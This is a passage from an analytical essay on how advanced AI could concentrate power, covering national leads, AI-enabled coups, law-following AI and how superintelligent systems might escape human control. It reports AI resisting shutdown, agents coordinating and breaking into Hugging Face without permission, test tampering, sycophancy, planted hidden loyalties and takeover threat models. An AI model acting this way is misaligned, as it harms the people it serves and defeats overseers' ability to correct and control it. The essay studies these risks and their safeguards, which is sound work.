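A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive equipment and buildings at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of this stock and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, its share would need to double every month to exceed everyone else's (2⁹ = 512). Davidson at first thought this unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because the company might already have been through a software intelligence explosion, but its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

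### Who gains from which explosion

A software intelligence explosion would favour whoever has the best algorithms and the most chips when it starts, because it needs little else. Davidson and colleagues think that it would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips and leading developers are, and that a single company could pull far ahead. If progress also required better chips, the leader would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and those firms could bargain for a share of the gains.

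An industrial explosion would spread power more widely, among the owners of mines, factories and power stations. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can force their people to consume less, which leaves more output to invest in growth. A country that wasn't the first to build superintelligence could then still lead in using it in industry, as long as it obtained a good enough copy in time.

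### Bombs, steam and conquistadors

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but the monopoly did not let it dictate terms. In 1948, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe if attacked. Soviet spies in the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped shorten the monopoly.

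The American nuclear monopoly lacked two things that might make an AI lead decisive. Having bombs did not help the United States invent the next weapon faster, whereas better AI can help build its own successor. Bombs also cannot govern a city, only destroy it, while AI systems and robots might be able to govern one. The case also shows that political will matters, because the United States had the strongest position any country had ever held and mostly chose not to press its advantage.

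Britain's industrial lead lasted longer and brought it greater gains. In the First Opium War (1839–42), British steamships and guns defeated China, whose economy was much larger. But Britain never came close to outgrowing the world. The economic historian Angus Maddison put its share of world output at about 9 per cent in 1870. Its economy grew slowly compared with the forecasts above, so other countries had decades to catch up. British laws against exporting machines and against skilled workers emigrating did not stop them. Samuel Slater memorised the design of British cotton-spinning machinery and took it to America in 1789. Germany and the United States had overtaken Britain in steel production by the end of the nineteenth century.

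The Spanish conquests are the best evidence that a small force can win without a large lead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses such cases to reject the idea, which he considers simplistic, that a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the Spaniards had better weapons and perhaps more skill or experience in strategy and diplomacy, but neither advantage was overwhelming. An AI system might therefore need only a modest advantage over people to take over.

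The usual objection is that disease helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, including an emperor, before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler and set off the civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand soldiers. That reply is fair for the Indian Ocean, but the Portuguese only won control of trade routes and harbours there and never ruled the large states inland.

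Local allies matter more for the comparison with AI. The great majority of Cortés's army came from peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so the conquest was partly a local war through which the Spaniards gained power. A company or an AI system could gain power in a similar way, by helping one side and making itself indispensable. The conquistadors also had the advantage of being unknown to the Aztecs and Incas. An AI company would lack that advantage today, because governments can read about AI companies in the news and prepare.

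### How quickly rivals catch up now

Leads in AI are currently short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place on a combined index of AI benchmarks for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model has held it for about seven weeks.

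Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, so these models show how quickly AI capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, the American government's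 AI testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

These figures cover models that companies have released or let others test. In a software intelligence explosion, the best systems might stay inside the company that built them, where rivals could not study their answers. As the first illustration shows, a four-month lag would also be a much larger gap in capability if progress were faster. But the lag might shrink if followers used AI to copy the leader and improve their own systems. A follower that automated its research a few months after the leader would go through the same acceleration, so the leader would have to use its lead within those months.

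### Hanson's case against a single winner

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson made the best-known argument that a single project is unlikely to take over the world. He held that progress comes mostly from many small improvements that different organisations make, then trade or copy. A project that cut itself off would have to do nearly everything better than everyone else combined. He also pointed out that farming and industry enriched the places that started early without leaving the rest of the world permanently behind, because ideas and goods spread.

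Hanson's argument fits today's AI industry well, because companies hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. It also fits manufacturing, since even the strongest AI company buys chips that depend on suppliers in many countries. It is weaker for software after full automation, when a company with millions of AI researchers might produce most of those small improvements itself and have little need to publish or trade them. The argument also concerns a single project, so it does not rule out a bloc of countries that trade with one another and leave the rest behind.

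### Defences improve too

A better attack matters less if AI also improves the defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later. Flaws in software are a good example. Let a program have 100 flaws, and let the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, on average

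100 · p · (1 − p).

The attacker has 9 flaws to use when both sides are poor at finding them (p = 0.1), 25 when both are fairly good (p = 0.5), and about 1 when both are excellent (p = 0.99).

Finding and repairing flaws protects software reliably only if the defender's tools are as good as the attacker's. If a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds 99 while the defender finds and repairs 50, the attacker still has about 50 to use. A large lead therefore removes the protection, though giving defenders early access to new models would restore part of it. Published repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the repairs, for about $1,000 each.

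Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) questions whether the balance depends mainly on technology, and argues that costs depend on how well organisations manage complicated systems. Slayton found that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend itself, because causing precise physical damage took years of skilled work. Automated labour could make that work much cheaper, so this finding may not hold after an intelligence explosion, but defenders would still need to manage their systems well.

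Nuclear weapons are the hardest defence to overcome. North Korea produces a tiny fraction of world output, yet much richer countries hesitate to attack it. Even a leader with 90 per cent of world output would not have a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power unless it could find and destroy the weapons, block their use or shoot down nearly all the missiles. Superintelligence might help with each of these, but the leader could not test the whole plan in advance, and it could lose several cities if the plan failed.

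### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might also act before the lead becomes decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because every major power could do this, none would gain by bidding for dominance. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

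Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the threat works only if a state notices the bid in time. A software intelligence explosion would run on chips the company already had, so satellites might show nothing new. If most of the acceleration comes late, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, a rival that waited for clear evidence might have only weeks left.

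The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because nuclear powers threaten to strike back after an attack that everybody can see, while a state that relies on sabotage has to act first, on uncertain intelligence, and may attack a project that was no threat. Even successful sabotage might only delay a project, as Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and a company can keep copies of its algorithms and models in many places. Chips are harder to replace, but destroying them means bombing another country's industry. The proposal seems more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a stable arrangement.

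### Why fear alone can start a conflict

Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who foresee a decisive lead could threaten or take action in advance. They may have reason to do so even if the leader is not aggressive. Suppose a rival values its present position at 100 and expects that an attack would stop the leader's project but reduce that value to 80. If it waits, it keeps 100 unless the leader comes to dominate it, in which case it keeps nothing. Attacking is then the better choice whenever the rival puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent.

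In 1914 some German generals preferred immediate war to war in 1917, when they expected Russia to have finished rearming. The side in the lead can feel similar pressure to act early. During the American nuclear monopoly, John von Neumann and others favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own arsenal. An AI leader that expected to lose its advantage within four months would have much less time to find another solution.

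False beliefs about a rival's progress are enough to cause alarm. A company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors may also frighten a foreign government, which cannot easily tell exaggeration from a real breakthrough. Inspections and shared incident reports, both of which Chan and colleagues recommend exploring, could lower that government's estimate of the danger. A leader's promise of restraint would do less by itself, because rivals can punish the leader for breaking it only while they are strong enough to do so, and they would lose that ability once the leader had a decisive strategic advantage.

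## How a small group could take power within a country

A group that wants to rule its own country has to overcome only the people and institutions within it, so it doesn't need a lead over the rest of the world. Until now, though, taking power this way has required the cooperation of many people. A president who refuses to leave office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets, police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny.

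### A coup that failed because people stayed at home

On 13 March 1920, several thousand soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The army did not defend the elected government, which fled. But Social Democratic leaders and the trade unions called a general strike. Millions of people stopped work, and Berlin lost electricity and train service. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and he gave up after four days.

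If AI systems had run the power stations, the ministries and the bank, and had obeyed whoever occupied the chancellor's office, the strike would have stopped very little. Kapp might then have kept power with the few thousand soldiers he already had.

Plotters also need secrecy, which gets harder with every person they approach. If a plot needs 20 people in key posts, and each has a 90 per cent chance of joining and otherwise reports it, the chance that all of them join is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines could replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five all join would be 59 per cent. The true chances would differ, because real plotters approach people they trust, and people join more readily when they expect the plot to succeed. But replacing people with machines would still leave far fewer who could report the plot.

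### How AI could do the work of people who refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and obey the law only when breaking it would get that person into trouble. In government, such agents could start legal proceedings, search tax records, break into computers, operate drones and give orders to human soldiers.

A human official has reasons to refuse an unlawful order. A later government might prosecute her for obeying, employment law protects her if she refuses, and she may think the order is wrong. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, see no reason to expect such motives in AI systems, which developers will optimise for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. Officials also talk to journalists and investigators. The world learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib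 in Iraq because insiders spoke up, but an AI system that handles government secrets will have been trained to keep them.

If automation took thirty years, people would still hold most government posts when the first abuses came to light, and legislators would have time to respond. An intelligence explosion could shorten this period to a year or two. Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate is that one company's chips could run 2 million AI researchers, about the number of civilians the US federal government employs. Many of these employees do physical work, and a good AI researcher might run a benefits office badly, but a shortage of computing power would not stop AI from replacing them.

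Government habits might slow the state's adoption of AI. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter call official adoption of software famously slow and clumsy, and they expect it to keep lagging behind the private sector. AI adoption would therefore be most sudden in a leader's own office, an intelligence agency or the AI company itself, which are also useful places to start a coup.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

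Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), an analysis for Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. No one has attempted such a coup, so they reason from what plotters have needed in the past and what AI could supply.

A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. In many countries, soldiers swear an oath to the constitution, and thousands of them interpret it for themselves. An automated force may have a single set of instructions, and if those put the commander above the law, every machine will follow his orders even when they are illegal. At first he could make the change openly, presenting it as a way to save money or keep up with foreign armies.

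People who build AI systems could use hidden loyalties to take power, even if they hold no public office. A company's leaders could train a system to serve them in secret. The system would pass the buyer's tests and work normally in a ministry or an army until it was time to act. Today many engineers take part in training a model, and any of them might notice and object. If AI does most of the research, fewer people will be able to notice, and the system could pass its hidden loyalty on to the successors it helps to build.

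Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. They might have the best help with strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks, and could use it to build influence long before they broke any law. Chan and colleagues mention using it to persuade particular decision-makers. This advantage would disappear when others got equally good systems. A hidden loyalty doesn't have that time limit, because it could be in a model that everybody uses.

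In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for the plotters' own AI systems to seize power if those systems had aims of their own, because the plotters would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them.

### Coups, gradual erosion and company power

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually within hours or days. An elected government can reach much the same position over several years by using powers it already has. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter describe several ways AI would help it do this. Fast-moving threats from AI would justify more frequent use of emergency powers. Surveillance would become cheap, and official propaganda would become more persuasive. AI could also convey the president's wishes to every level of government and check that each decision followed them. Many of these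 things are possible with existing systems.

A company can become powerful without taking over the government. If ministries, banks and hospitals ran on one firm's AI, officials would hesitate to fine the firm or refuse its requests. This would reduce public control, but the firm would still need courts to enforce its contracts and police to protect its data centres. It would rule the country only if it could ignore or direct those institutions, for example through a hidden loyalty to the firm in the AI systems they use.

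These differences affect which remedies would work. AI that refuses illegal orders could stop a coup, but it would carry out the orders of a government that first changed the law. Breaking up a dominant company might restore competition but would not restrain a president with an obedient army.

### A safety measure that creates unequal access

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its safety rules. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full capabilities.

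Such a limit is reasonable because it gives defenders, such as hospitals, time to repair the worst flaws before general release gives criminals the tool too.

But the same limit gives a few people an ability that nobody else can match or easily check. A newspaper that suspected the government of breaking into its computers could not use an equally good system to look for evidence. The company also decides who joins the group, and a government might press the company to admit government agencies and exclude their critics. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list the trade-off between preventing misuse and avoiding a concentration of power in government as a question that still needs research.

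Restricting access to a dangerous cyber tool seems to me the better choice, provided that the people with access aren't all on one side. They could include independent security researchers and experts who work for the legislature or the courts. The company could keep records of every use for an outside auditor and set a date to review the restriction. The unequal access is temporary as long as open models catch up within months, but an intelligence explosion would make even those months far more valuable.

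### Would courts and other institutions stop it?

Coups are illegal, and democracies have institutions to resist them. O'Keefe and colleagues use a small example to show how AI could weaken those institutions. A prison warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner, so he forges a doctor's note to make the pharmacy withhold the prisoner's medicine. This permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under present American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages.

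If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it is not a legal person. The pharmacist acted in good faith, and in some states the government itself is immune from such suits. The prisoner has lost every means of redress, even though the law hasn't changed.

The gap arises because the law expects people to carry out orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) evaluates the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues and places it within agency law, the rules for those who act on someone else's behalf. These rules keep an employer from profiting by having somebody else commit an offence, but they assume that the one who acts remains answerable for breaking the law, which isn't true of AI.

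Legislators could close this gap by making the state liable for what its AI systems do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself, and the speed of AI systems makes the problem worse. A court can normally order officials to stop before they do serious harm, but if AI systems carry out thousands of actions in an afternoon, judges may only be able to award compensation afterwards. Courts also depend on others to enforce their rulings. In the United States, the marshals who do so belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

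The objection is stronger in countries that divide power widely. American states run their own elections and have their own police, so someone who controlled Washington would still face fifty other governments. AI would have to overcome all of them or persuade most of them to wait. That makes it harder to seize power suddenly than to take powers away from states and courts one at a time.

### Soldiers and competing developers

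Using physical force still requires people. The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, and even after full automation, factories would need years to build enough robots to replace them. Until then, plotters would have to persuade or deceive human soldiers, and any soldier could refuse.

I think this is the best reason to doubt that such a coup is close. But it offers less protection than you might expect from the number of troops, because a coup needs only enough force to hold a few important places while everyone else stands aside, as most of the German army did in 1920. Armed drones could help hold those places before robots can replace infantry. The danger would rise as armies automated, and fear of foreign rivals gives them a reason to automate quickly.

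Competition between AI developers is another obstacle. If several companies have systems of similar strength, one company's rivals can help the government or the public detect and defend against an attack. Leads in AI have recently been short enough to make this plausible. But competition doesn't help if the army buys all its systems from one company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments obtain AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

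The suppliers would also have to be independent of the government. A state that can give orders to every AI company on its territory can make all of them serve the same leader. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no single government could control them all.

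### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in government to obey their superiors only within the law. An agent would refuse an order to arrest an opposition leader without legal grounds, even if it concluded that nobody would find out. Citizens would then regain some of the protection that human officials provide, and perhaps more, since developers can design a machine's behaviour but not a civil servant's. O'Keefe and colleagues also want agents to show that they reliably follow the law before filling sensitive government posts. They note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

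Instructing an AI system to obey the law does not guarantee that it will. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Even an agent that sincerely tried to obey the law would need to know what the law required, and in a constitutional crisis that is often disputed in the cases that matter most.

If each agent relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it across the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues instead consider having agents predict how a court would rule. The predictions would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance that someone bribes the judge. Such predictions also give little guidance on the many limits on presidential power that never come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind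 the executive branch, so a president might claim the right to tell the agents that his own orders were lawful.

Giving judges the final say concentrates power in a different way. If one district judge could change the behaviour of every government agent with a single ruling, that judge would be far more powerful than any judge today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest leaving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

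Laws written for people may also allow AI systems to do too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a human performs them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer is allowed to watch who enters a building, but if a million AI agents watched every building, political opponents would have nowhere to meet in private. Concepts such as intent are also hard to apply to AI systems, and conspiracy and treason both depend on intent.

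Law-following AI is still mostly a research proposal. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming that they agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves think that perhaps the most significant objection is that it could slow down the government's use of AI. They also doubt the simpler alternative, banning AI agents from government, because officials may need trusted AI to supervise the systems that private companies build.

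### Published rules, audits and wider access

Governments could publish the rules that their AI systems follow. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants a system to behave. Citizens and legislators could then see whose orders take priority and what the system is meant to do when an order breaks the law. Secrecy would limit publication in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where abuse could do the most harm. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the system in use is the one the document describes.

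An audit for hidden loyalties would look for behaviour that the published rules leave out. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a language model with a secret aim and asked them to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, did not.

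The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it comes from one model with a fairly harmless aim. A company that wanted to hide a loyalty could try to keep the relevant training data from the auditors, or train the system to act on the loyalty only when it receives a rare signal. Nobody has yet shown that an audit can reliably find a loyalty that a skilled and well-funded developer wants to hide.

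Wider access to AI would bring other institutions' abilities closer to the government's. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether AI could help Congress draft laws quickly in response to an abuse, or help citizens find out when an agency has violated their rights. They also raise the possibility of government systems that automatically obey court orders and report serious wrongdoing to Congress. Chan and colleagues want civil society to have timely access to systems that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI.

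These measures would help least where the members of an institution do not want to resist. A president can decide alone, while Congress has 535 members, who often disagree and may support the president's party. An automatic reporting system could send false alarms or expose real secrets, and whoever controlled its settings could switch it off. Governments have not tried most of these safeguards at scale, so the case for them is largely theoretical.

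### Who controls the power to slow AI?

Slowing AI development is one way to gain time for these safeguards. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to limit automated AI research, including options to pause particular work in data centres. They also warn that if such a power were badly designed, a government could use it to slow research at every company except a favoured one.

Suppose a president can suspend any AI project on safety grounds. Four companies are developing similar systems, and one of them has agreed to build an AI workforce loyal to him. He suspends the other three for six months. At today's pace of AI progress, that would give the favoured company a moderate lead. During an intelligence explosion, it might give the company capabilities that the others could not match before the president used them. A safety measure would then have removed the competitors that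 could have stopped him from taking power.

If the government had no power to intervene, unelected company executives would make the same decisions. The law could instead limit the power to slow AI by setting the conditions for a pause in advance and applying them equally to all companies and to the government's own projects. A pause could end automatically unless the legislature renewed it, and a court could quickly examine the evidence with help from experts who did not work for the president or the companies. These procedures would slow the response to a real emergency, so legislators would have to design and rehearse them before one began.

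## Could superintelligent systems escape human control?

The safeguards against a coup mostly assume that AI systems obey somebody, whether a president, a company or a court. Premise 6 concerns systems that stop obeying anyone. The case that superintelligent systems could take over has four premises of its own:

1. The systems could overpower people who resisted them.
2. They would have goals that conflict with human interests.
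3. They would have the opportunity to act on those goals.
4. People could not correct them in time.

A takeover requires all four. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards when circumstances change, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile.

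### Could they overpower people?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems about as capable as skilled people working from home could defeat humanity if there were very many of them. Many people assume that this would take a vastly superhuman mind. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, covers who would win if AI systems attacked and leaves aside why they would.

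The numbers follow from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computing power used for training could then run

10³⁰ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky also estimates several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Even without bodies, they could do harm by paying, persuading or threatening people to act for them and by operating machines remotely.

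Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the computers would make a takeover harder, but he expects that such a large population of AI systems would find some way to run where the authorities could not easily reach them.

But large numbers alone don't bring victory. India and China each have more than a billion people, and neither could defeat the rest of the world. Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on his assumption that the AI systems all act together. They would also need factories and power stations, which people run today, so his argument is much stronger for a world in which robots already do most physical work.

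In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument on the quality of a superintelligence's thinking rather than its quantity. They expect a superintelligence to win with technology that people cannot foresee, so they think it is a mistake to demand an exact account of how it would do so. Similarly, someone playing chess against the best program can predict that it will win without knowing which moves it will make.

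In chess, though, both sides start with equal forces and know all the rules. A good player who starts with enough extra pieces can beat the best program, and humanity would start with nearly all the pieces. New physical technology also takes experiments, which a superintelligence would have to arrange without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a list of known defences cannot rule out an unknown weapon, but for the same reason nobody can test their claim. Their claim is most plausible for software, where a system could experiment quickly and out of sight.

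### Would their goals conflict with ours?

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing the systems' goals line by line, so a system may learn something slightly different from what its developers intended. A coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might learn to write good programs, or to tamper with the tests.

A small error of this kind may not matter, but there is an argument, called instrumental convergence, that it could matter a great deal. Some things, such as money, computing power and not being shut down, would help systems achieve very different final goals. A system meant to cure a disease and one meant to maximise a company's profits would both fail if somebody switched them off first.

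In a toy example, a machine can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a nine in ten chance that it does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general mathematical results of this type in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

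The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

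| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

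Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. These numbers are personal judgments, but they illustrate how someone can doubt most of the steps and still find the risk worth worrying about.

David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the mathematical results fall well short of establishing the conclusion people draw from them. He says that even if power would be useful for most goals, it does not follow that a system would go as far as disempowering humanity to get it. J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He finds that even a system with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but thinks this only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

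The toy example has the same weakness, because developers do not pick goals at random and can reward a system for accepting shutdown. Many goals are also limited. For example, a system that only has to finish a report by Friday gains little from controlling a power station.

These objections refute the claim that nearly any superintelligence would try to take over, but they are less reassuring about the systems that companies most want to sell. Those systems would run a business or a research programme for months, overcoming obstacles with little supervision. Training a system to be persistent could make it treat human interference as another obstacle.

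El Louadi points out that current models tend to flatter their users and agree with them too readily, which looks more like excessive deference than a drive for power. But a system that has learned to please people may also learn to hide bad news from them.

Experiments that test whether AI models resist shutdown are hard to interpret. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems, sometimes even after being told to let it run. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of the maths, and the models they tested complied. The original behaviour may have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

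In a larger incident in July 2026, described by Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on cyber evaluations coordinated with one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that copies of an existing system can organise themselves and cross limits their operators set. It also weakens El Louadi's November 2025 claim that nobody had seen signs of strategic behaviour. But it doesn't show that the agents had any lasting goal beyond the evaluation, or that a superintelligence would behave the same way. People could also still respond, and OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

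### Would they have the opportunity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that people can let AI become more capable while limiting its power, for example through monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

Luuk makes this distinction more precise. He argues that intelligence achieves little without relevant knowledge, and that knowledge achieves little without control, meaning the set of actions a system is able and allowed to carry out. In his simulation of digital research, a very intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow authorisation. The intelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so it spent most of its time waiting for approval.

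That result assumes that the agent cannot get around the approvals or talk people into granting them. A superintelligence might do both. Companies also have reasons to remove the approvals. An AI purchasing manager that has to ask before every order is safer but less useful, and a firm that requires approval may lose business to one that doesn't. The distinction between intelligence and power is sound and helps identify what to protect, but people may still fail to protect it.

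A stronger obstacle is that an escaped system would still depend on people to run power stations, repair computers and make chips. It would have to wait until robots could replace these workers before disabling human society, or it would soon lose the machines it runs on.

But waiting is also risky for the system, because developers replace their best models every few months and a successor might have different goals. If the system acts early, it will probably fail and alert everybody to the danger, but if it waits, people may retrain or retire it first. This dilemma is one of the better reasons to expect failed attempts before a successful one, and people could learn from those failures.

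The system might escape the dilemma if it could pass its goals on to its successors, or if AI capabilities grew so fast that only weeks passed between being too weak to win and being strong enough. Both are more likely during an intelligence explosion.

Another obstacle is that the world will contain many AI systems, with different developers and different goals. One company's system might gain more by reporting a rival's plot than by joining it. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems does not help people if the systems are willing to coordinate against humans, because the total strength of AI compared with that of humans is then what matters.

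His reply is convincing only if the systems would coordinate. Copies of one model have the same training and faults, so they are the most likely to act together, as they did in July. Systems from separate companies would have to find common goals and trust one another to keep a bargain. Having a variety of systems therefore offers real protection, but that protection disappears if one model runs most of the economy or one company gets far ahead of the others.

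### Could people correct them in time?

People usually make new technology safe by studying its failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and manufacturers fix it in other aircraft of that type. An intelligence explosion would disrupt this process in several ways.

The most obvious way an intelligence explosion could make AI harder to control is by leaving less time to learn from failures. Suppose investigating a serious AI incident takes three months. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the software in use when the investigation ends is about 1.6 times as efficient as the software that failed. If progress is ten times faster, it is about 100 times as efficient (2^(30/4.5)). The investigators would understand the old system, but their findings might not apply to the new one.

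People would also understand less of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. A researcher who has not trained a model in two years may approve a dangerous change because she no longer knows what a normal change looks like. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

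Flaws could also spread from one generation to the next, because AI systems would write the training data, the code and the safety tests for their successors. They might pass on flaws deliberately, to preserve their goals, or by repeating their own mistakes. Hidden loyalties that people plant in an AI system could spread in a similar way. If each new generation has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that the tests miss, the chance that at least one of ten generations acquires one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. This chance is the same however quickly the generations follow one another, but people would have far longer to notice a flaw if the ten generations took ten years than if they came in rapid succession.

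AI could also help with oversight. Systems that do research a hundred times faster than people could check code, monitor other systems and work on safety just as quickly. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that have already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, an explosion might not widen the gap.

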